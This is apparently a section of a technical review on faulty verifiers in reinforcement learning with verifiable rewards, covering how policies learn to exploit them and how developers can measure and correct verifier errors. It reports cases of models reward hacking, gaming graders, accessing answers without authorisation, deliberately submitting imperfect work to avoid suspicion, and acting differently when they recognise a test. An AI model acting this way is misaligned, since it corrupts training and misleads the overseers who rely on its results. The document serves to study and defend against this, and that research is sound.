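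### Why one trigger stalls training and another ruins it

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by whether the trigger tends to appear in better or worse responses. They score each rollout with the exact verifier, calculate its advantage $A^*$ and average this over the rollouts that contain trigger $t$. The result is the trigger's *conditional advantage*:

$$C(t) = \operatorname{mean}\big[A^* \mid \text{the rollout contains } t\big]$$

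Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If "Certainly" appears in two correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33. If "python" appears only in two wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −1.

They tested this on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases, each appearing in 5 to 15% of the starting model's responses. They trained a separate model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern.

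| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Uses the phrase in correct additions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Uses the phrase in correct solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct solutions without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |

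Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common but mostly disappeared if they were rare, because correct responses without them also earned rewards and soon outnumbered the responses that contained them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and caused a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

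A verifier's error rate alone does not predict how much it harms training. The first and last phrases in the table were about equally common at the start, yet final accuracy was 68% with the first and 2% with the last. When errors were random, a verifier that accepted half of all wrong responses lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points.

A verifier can do more damage after its error rate falls. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted approximate answers and made it accept them only when they were above the correct value, or only when they were below it. This lowered the starting false positive rate, but both models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors teach the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

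The outcome also depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the tests with a small Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so that trigger did no harm. Accepting approximate answers had only made the other models plateau, but it made this one collapse at nearly every tolerance they tried, probably because it could already produce near misses. A larger model was no safer. OLMo3-32B followed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter version.

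Some triggers are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. Triggers also do less damage when they work less reliably. When the verifier wrongly rewarded "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was slow but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the policy ignored the trigger. One likely reason is that once the policy solves more than half of its problems, trying to solve the problem earns more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time.

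Similarly, the leaky MBPP tests described earlier may have done little damage because the wrong programs they accepted had little in common.

### How often an oracle had to step in

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. For the errors that caused a plateau, using the exact verifier in one step out of ten restored most of the lost accuracy. For "python", occasional exact steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact verifier every second step. With 256 rollouts per step, a 500-step run would need 12,800 exact checks if the exact verifier were used every tenth step and 64,000 if it were used every second step.

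In most runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so nearly all the useful signal came from the steps scored by the oracle. Using an oracle this way keeps training on track, but the policy still produces the trigger.

### Using J in practice

J is most useful for deciding whether a verifier is worth using at all, and a fairly small sample is enough for this. If someone checks 100 correct and 100 wrong responses and finds error rates of 30% and 10% respectively, J is 0.6, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11. A value near or below zero means the verifier needs repair, and a longer training run won't help.

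When errors are random, J and the policy's accuracy also give a rough estimate of how much extra training is needed. Reducing false positives should help more than an equal reduction in false negatives on problems the policy usually fails, and less on problems it usually solves.

An average J can hide problems on which J is negative. If J is 0.8 on 90% of the problems and −0.3 on the rest, perhaps because of wrong reference answers, the average is still 0.69. The derivation applies to each problem separately, so training would tend to make the policy worse on that 10%. Calculating J by topic or source, as well as overall, helps to find these problems.

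J also needs to be remeasured during training. In the runs with word triggers, it fell towards zero as the policy learned to produce the word, while the training reward kept rising. Periodically checking a new sample of rollouts with an oracle would catch this, provided that the checks happen before the policy is damaged.

A developer can't tell from J whether the errors share a trigger, or whether that trigger comes with good or bad reasoning. To find out, the developer can look for features that the wrongly accepted responses have in common, then measure each feature's frequency and conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues estimated both from 9,216 responses by the starting model. The method requires an oracle and some idea of which features to look for, and it can miss a trigger that the policy hardly ever produces at the start.

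## Which errors the policy learns to exploit

Training reinforces a verifier's error only if the policy produces the error's trigger and the verifier accepts the result often enough, as the arithmetic experiments with word triggers showed.

### Exposure to a flaw

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combined these two conditions to predict which flaw in an LLM judge a policy will exploit first. The *propensity* $p_f$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of pattern $f$, such as a reply with no answer. The judge's false-positive rate for that pattern, $\text{FPR}_f$, is the share of problems on which it accepts it. With $N$ rollouts per training step, the pattern's *exposure* is

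$$E_f = N \cdot p_f \cdot \text{FPR}_f$$

This is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training. Suppose each step has 256 rollouts and there are two patterns, A and B.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts | 2% | 1% |
| Rollouts per step | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Accepted by the judge | 61% | 90% |
| Rewarded rollouts per step (exposure) | 3.1 | 2.3 |

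A test of the judge alone would make B look more dangerous, but A earns rewards faster and should take hold first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and 14 known patterns, including lone symbols, random text and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The policy wrote these patterns unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the team fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%. This changed how often the policy wrote each pattern without changing the judges.

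They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with a judge as the only reward. A separate checker identified the wrong answers that the judge accepted. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of these answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two. Of the 36 runs, 24 tested four judges on hard or easy problems with the three versions of the policy, nine tested three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without added patterns.

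Exposure improved less on the false-positive rate when predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exploited patterns had higher exposure than unexploited ones in 97% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in 94%. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance.

The added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, far more than a developer would include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would rank the two patterns differently from either propensity or acceptance alone, and recorded their predictions before training. In two runs that resemble the example above, a pattern with 2.1 to 2.2% propensity and 61% acceptance beat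 one with 0.4 to 0.6% propensity and 90% acceptance. In two others, the policy wrote the winning pattern less often than the other, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The predictions were right in all six runs.

The timing was also fairly predictable. In the main runs, the policy began exploiting a pattern after being rewarded for it 234 to 804 times, at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the pattern's exposure. This formula gives about step 90 for A and, if A were absent, about step 120 for B. In the runs with two patterns, exploitation began 27 to 38% earlier than the formula predicted.

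### Why hard problems make exploitation more likely

Among the runs with added patterns, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The original policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven.

GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

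$$\frac{\text{FPR}_f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. With $q$ = 21%, pattern A has an average advantage of +0.98 and B has +1.69. With $q$ = 64%, A falls to −0.06 and B to +0.54. On easy problems, training would therefore slightly discourage A, even though A still earns about three rewards per step. This helps explain why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread in the easy runs. (The two sets also drew on different problem sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

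The same comparison explains why a second exploit can replace the first. Once A fills most groups, the average reward approaches 61%, and A no longer has an advantage. B responses still earn a reward 90% of the time, so B can spread if the policy still produces it. The second exploit replaced the first in three of the four runs where the first had the lower false-positive rate. Exposure on the starting model therefore predicts only the first exploit.

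Blocking one pattern doesn't make the judge safe. When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, the policy exploited a different pattern each time. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had dominated before, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

Even judges released in 2026 differ widely in vulnerability. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one type of reply that contained no answer on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems.

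The study's main limitation is that it used one small policy and patterns researchers already knew about. Without the added examples, the policy didn't exploit anything in 300 steps. Larger policies and longer runs can find exploits unaided, as happened in the collapse that led Zhao and colleagues to study empty replies.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy learned to fool

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to recognize correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Its recall on those answers rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either the original or the fine-tuned model to review Math-Verify's rejections.

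At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward matched GPT-4o's grades until about iteration 450. The reward then rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell, and the policy's test accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text.

Even before the collapse, the policy's best benchmark average with the more accurate verifier was only 55.6, little better than with Math-Verify alone and below the 57.3 it reached with the less accurate original model.

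The original model was vulnerable too, but Huang and colleagues' policy didn't exploit it. They suspect the policy was too weak to find the model's flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested both verifiers with the same starting policies, and their results suggest a more specific explanation, which is that the original model accepted the exploitable patterns less often. The fine-tuned model accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned model in all three runs and the original in one.

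The prompt, as well as fine-tuning, may have contributed to the difference. In both studies, the fine-tuned model saw the question and the original did not. Showing a judge the question can make it accept more empty replies, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers such as xVerify, which give a verdict without writing reasoning first. They argue that a response can steer a judge's written reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. xVerify resisted exploitation in both studies, but it is only one family of models, so its training data could also explain the result.

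### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Some exploits are harder to spot because the response looks like a serious attempt. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles that describe several trains and show which ones go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes.

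To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and rechecked the same response. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of the old names doesn't. Some responses contained a list disguised as a general rule, and this test caught those too.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Lists accepted, out of 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
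| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Nearly all the lists came from the harder half of the puzzles. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini produced more real solutions but also more lists.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR gave such a list. This is weak evidence that RLVR is the cause, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models and the groups also differ in other ways. OLMo 3 32B was trained with RLVR and also gave no lists, but OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, gave 13.

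Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier as the reward and one with the renaming test. In the run with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the score on the renaming test leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero.

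A list of names works on every puzzle, so a policy that learns this trick on one puzzle can use it on all the others. The leaky MBPP tests, by contrast, let through scattered errors.

### Padding an explanation

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward for every response. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because the rules are fully known, the program can work out which features those were.

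The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with various faulty verifiers and compared the results with those from training on the exact score. The starting model's true score was 0.73 out of 1.

| What the reward checked | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) | The policy cited fewer irrelevant features |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 (two runs) | The policy cited more features |
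| Whether the features that mattered are cited | 0.69 | The policy cited more features |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.71 | Almost every rollout got full reward, so there was little to learn from |
| LLM judge's reading of the citations | 0.87 | About the same as with the exact score |

Neither the second nor the third reward penalizes citing an irrelevant feature. In one explanation, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first run with the second reward, the verifier's score on new cases reached 0.94, although the true score had fallen. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on their length would have missed the irrelevant features.

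The LLM judge did no measurable harm, although it scored the policy's explanations too generously at first. It seldom gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, and in GRPO the ranking of explanations matters more than the overall level of their scores.

Heavy random noise lowered the true score to 0.64, about as much as padding did, but the noisy verifier also gave the policy low scores. With padding, the reward was very high while the explanations got worse, so a developer watching only the reward would have noticed the damage from noise but not from padding.

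The team repeated the padding experiment in ten other setups, varying the model, software and numerical precision. The faulty reward lowered the true score in all ten, and the drop was clear in seven. But the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The results are good evidence that such a reward encourages padding, but they don't establish how much the true score will fall.

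Padding can also look like an improvement on a different task. On real access rules not seen in training, the policy that had learned to pad got the highest overall F1 score of any version tested. It cited nearly all the features that mattered, which outweighed its low precision.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

Meta's Gaia2 benchmark tests agents in simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *GAIA2*, 2026). It checks details such as an email's ID exactly and uses an LLM judge for flexible ones such as a message's wording. In a test on 450 human-labelled attempts, 99% of the attempts the verifier accepted were correct.

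An earlier version of the verifier failed when the team used it as a reward in training. On search tasks, it checked only the agent's final message, so the verdict depended heavily on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code-like text, and the judge accepted one message that contained no useful information. Adding a check on the style of the message stopped the exploit in later runs.

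Exact checks gave little protection here because the judge graded almost everything in these tasks. The 99% figure also comes from various models' attempts at the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier.

### Effects beyond the training task

Training on an exploit can change how a model behaves on other types of problem, so a developer who tests only the type where the exploit works can miss some of its effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), in which training on overt reward hacking made models more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those used in training.

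They suggest this happens because the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't mean disobeying. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still have undesirable effects on later behavior.

They also measured *reward-seeking*, which is how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary behavior because following the grader and following the developer lead to the same actions whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse.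 Any difference in behavior between the copies then shows whether the model follows the grader or the developer.

The team checked the method on three models it had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

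| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Their main effect was to make it much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it believed would be rewarded.

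On programming tasks, the late versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early versions did, even on trivial choices such as quotation marks. A gpt-oss-120b model trained to reward-hack showed the same tendency more strongly. Changing its beliefs about the grader changed its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. These results come from models without safety training or with deliberately harmful training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

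Reward-seeking could also make exposure harder to measure. A policy that reasons about its grader may deliberately look for a flaw that it almost never triggers by chance, so a sample of the starting policy's responses could greatly underestimate the risk.

### What developers and outside testers report about recent models

Højmark and colleagues collected evidence from Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its work to match. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

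Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited tasks differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward, which suggests that this representation had helped it earn reward.

In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. A developer who checked only for implausibly high scores could miss such an exploit.

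Evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which includes written reasoning about how the model's work will be graded. The card also warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show the model is reliable in other settings.

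One reason for this caution is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

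*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal test in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on hardly any of the tasks designed to tempt it, but it exploited a real flaw in how another benchmark graded a programming task. The results come from a few days of work, but they suggest that a model can do well on tests for cheating and still exploit the weaknesses of an ordinary verifier.

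## Measuring a verifier and repairing it

The logs of a training run don't show which rewards were mistakes, as Everitt and colleagues' theorem suggests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a verifier that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. An alarm based on the logs would go off equally often whether or not the verifier accepts wrong responses. They also prove that no adjustment based only on the logs can guarantee fewer rewards for wrong responses without taking rewards away from correct ones.

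The proof assumes that any accepted response might be wrong. A developer usually knows more than that (for example, that a lone colon is never a correct answer) and so can find some faults from the logs. Finding the others requires comparing a sample of verdicts with an oracle's.

### Sampling and labelling

The sample should come from the policy being trained, using the training problems and prompt, because error rates depend on the source of the responses. Nearly all the published rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of responses instead. The simplest method is to draw rollouts at random, run the verifier on all of them, and have the oracle label each one without seeing the verifier's verdict. The oracle could be an expert or a much larger test suite.

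Choosing which responses to examine by hand according to the verifier's verdict makes the results harder to interpret. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, where the policy disproves a false theorem by giving a counterexample, and a program that a language model wrote for that theorem checks it. One of the researchers examined 101 accepted responses and 76 rejected ones, and agreed with 99 of the acceptances and 74 of the rejections.

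The two mistakes among 101 acceptances give an error rate of 2.0%, but this is a share of accepted responses, not of wrong ones. To find the false-positive rate, a developer also needs $s$, the share of all rollouts that the verifier accepts. If $e_a$ is the share of acceptances that are mistaken and $e_r$ the share of rejections that are mistaken, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{s\,e_a}{s\,e_a + (1-s)(1-e_r)}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{(1-s)\,e_r}{(1-s)\,e_r + s\,(1-e_a)}$$

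Zouak and colleagues' figures imply that a verifier that accepts half of all rollouts has a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 2.6%. If it accepts only 5%, the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the false-negative rate rises to 34%. Their trained policies solved about half of the test problems, so the first pair of rates is probably closer to the actual ones.

Sampling by verdict still makes sense when correct responses are rare, since a random sample would contain too few of them. The formulas then convert the results into error rates.

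### An example with 400 rollouts

Suppose that a developer samples 400 rollouts at random and the oracle finds 100 correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Wrong | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 103 | 297 | 400 |

The false-positive rate is 15/300 = 5% and the false-negative rate is 12/100 = 12%. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ responses, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$) is

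$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives about 3% to 8% for the false-positive rate and 7% to 20% for the false-negative rate. The second interval is wider because the sample has fewer correct responses. Youden's J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.12 = 0.83, plus or minus about 0.07. Of the 103 rewarded rollouts, 15 (about 15%) are wrong.

The oracle makes mistakes too. It disagrees with the verifier on only 27 rollouts here, so a person can read them all. If 5 of the 15 apparent false positives are actually correct responses, the false-positive rate falls to 10/295, or 3.4%. In Zhang's review of leaky tests, only about half of the apparent false positives were really wrong, so this check is probably worth the time. Reading only the disagreements can't reveal responses that the oracle and the verifier both misjudged, so it helps to read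 a few of the agreements too.

The next step is to split the results by problem type. The same 400 rollouts might divide like this:

| Answer type | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 3 of 240 | 6 of 90 | 0.92 |
| Numbers with units | 12 of 60 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 |

Despite an overall J of 0.83, the verifier is good on one type of answer and nearly useless on the other. But the 60% false-negative rate for answers with units comes from only ten responses, and its confidence interval is 31% to 83%. The developer should label more answers with units before deciding what to repair.

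### Probing for triggers

If the policy triggers a verifier fault once in 10,000 rollouts, a sample of 400 rollouts has only a 4% chance of including it, yet training could make that fault common. Developers can look for such faults by writing responses designed to fool the verifier.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests a verifier with a program that alters responses in known ways. An altered response might state the right number in passing without marking a final answer, or contain code that prints the expected output instead of returning it. The verifier under test and a stricter one both check each altered response. The cases to inspect are those that only the first verifier accepts.

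Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 responses that Ray had labelled as wrong. All ten mentioned the reference value but didn't mark a final answer, so a developer who doesn't require the marking might count them as correct. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of all 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third tool, which checks the format of tool calls, rejected all 80 faulty calls, but this isn't evidence of accuracy because it failed to parse any of them.

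Adding repairs one at a time shows which ones reduce errors. Ray started with a deliberately bad mathematics checker that accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, but tightening the numerical tolerance led the checker to reject the remaining 28. These were simple, artificial cases, so a checker that makes no errors on them may still make errors in training.

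Probes should include correct responses too, or a verifier that rejects everything will get a perfect score. Froger and colleagues tested their agent verifier by changing a reference list of actions in ways they knew would keep it valid or make it invalid.

When the reward is a score instead of a yes or no, J isn't defined, but a developer can test whether the verifier ranks responses correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues measured *selection error*, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two responses, with ties counting as half. They calculated it before training, using explanations whose true scores they knew. The verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50.4%, no better than chance, compared with 20.8% for the verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision.

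They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average, and used a short trial run to see how often every rollout got the same reward. Together, these two measurements predicted the kind of damage that training would do, but not how much.

Once probing has found several triggers, Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure can help decide which to fix first.

### What to watch during training

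The measurements need repeating as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting an oracle's reward alongside the training reward throughout.

The two rewards won't match exactly even if nothing goes wrong. If the policy's accuracy is $a$ and the error rates stay the same, the expected training reward is $\text{FPR} + J\,a$. For the example verifier, this is 0.26 at 25% accuracy and 0.55 at 60%, so the training reward should fall below the oracle's as the policy improves. If the training reward is 0.70 when the oracle measures 60% accuracy, the verifier has become much more lenient. To give that reward, it must accept at least a quarter of the wrong responses, even if it accepts every correct one.

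Accuracy can also fall while the reward rises. For example, the verifier might accept 60% of rollouts at one point and 70% later, while the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong grows from 10% to 25%. The share of all rollouts that are both accepted and correct then falls from 54% to 52.5%. Moya and colleagues show that this happens whenever the loss of correct responses from the growing share of mistakes exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

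Sudden changes in format or length are very easy to monitor. Responses may shrink, as with the empty openings, or grow, as with the rubrics. In Zhu and Kang's runs with wrong labels, responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training on clean labels. Monitoring length alone would have missed the padded explanations, so it also helps to track task-specific measures, such as the number of features cited.

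The share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward is another useful sign. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the decision, the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

Pass rates over many samples can show a loss that single-attempt scores don't, as they did in Zhu and Kang's experiment. Results for individual problems are even more informative. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lin, Kuai and colleagues on majority-vote training, in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average score on single attempts stayed flat or rose.

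Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, is less reliable. It was 9% lower on average in Zhu and Kang's runs with wrong labels, but it also falls in healthy training as the policy settles on good solutions. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy as a sign of health.

### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates but can't improve the verifier, they can adjust the rewards instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this, both of which treat errors as random.

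The *backward correction* replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

For the example verifier, an accepted response gets a reward of (1 − 0.05)/0.83 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.83 = −0.06. A correct response is accepted 88% of the time, so its average reward is 0.88 × 1.14 − 0.12 × 0.06 = 1. A wrong response averages 0.05 × 1.14 − 0.95 × 0.06 = 0. The corrected reward therefore equals the true one on average, but individual rewards get more extreme as J shrinks. With a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 50%, the rewards are +6 and −4, so the policy needs many more rollouts before the errors average out.

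The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It changes how strongly each response counts in the update, and weights with the required property are

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} & \text{if accepted} \\ -(1-\text{FNR}) & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

In the example, these weights are 0.12 and −0.88. A correct response then has an average weight of 0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0, and a wrong one has an average weight of 0.05 × 0.12 − 0.95 × 0.88 = −0.83, which is −J. Training makes wrong responses less likely, so correct ones become more likely. The weights never exceed 1 in absolute value, which helps explain why Cai and colleagues found this version more stable under heavy noise.

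To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they have a small language model recheck a share of the rule-based checker's rejections, which Gupta and Joshi set at about 10%. In the example, rechecking all 297 rejections would recover 12 correct responses and give an estimate of 12/(103 + 12) = 10.4%. This is slightly too low because it counts the 15 false positives as correct. A tenth of the rejections would contain only about one correct response, so the estimate has to combine results from many training steps.

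According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment with injected false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it improved on an ordinary rule-based reward by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Why GRPO cancels the simple correction

The backward correction only shifts and rescales the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which undoes both changes. If exactly one rollout in a group of eight is accepted, its advantage is +2.65 with or without the correction. Gupta and Joshi note that the corrections therefore have to act after this normalization.

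El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, offer two solutions. One is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors, $\sqrt{Z}$, where

$$Z = \operatorname{var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\bar r)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

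and $\bar r$ is the group's average corrected reward. The second term removes the variation that the verifier's errors add.

This estimate is very noisy in small groups. If the example verifier accepts seven of eight rollouts, the correction changes the rejected one's advantage from −2.65 to −6.2. But this verifier rejects about one in eight correct responses, so the lone rejection may well be a mistake, and the correction would then increase the mistake's effect on training.

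The table gives some of their results with Dr. GRPO when they flipped verdicts at random. The first three rows are for GSM8K and the last is for MATH.

| Policy | FPR and FNR | No noise | Noise, uncorrected | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
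| Qwen3-4B | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction usually recovered part of the loss. In the third row, the corrected run beat the run without noise, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularizing effect.

A simpler explanation is possible. The correction uses one pair of error rates for all problems, so in Dr. GRPO it multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change which responses the policy favors. A developer could get much the same effect by weakening the penalty, so the natural way to judge the method is to compare it with training under a weaker penalty.

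They also tested real reward models. To measure both error rates, they set aside 20% of GSM8K, about 1,500 problems, and altered numbers in half of the correct answers. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 on programming. Altered answers may be easier to reject than the policy's own mistakes, so the measured false-positive rates could be too low.

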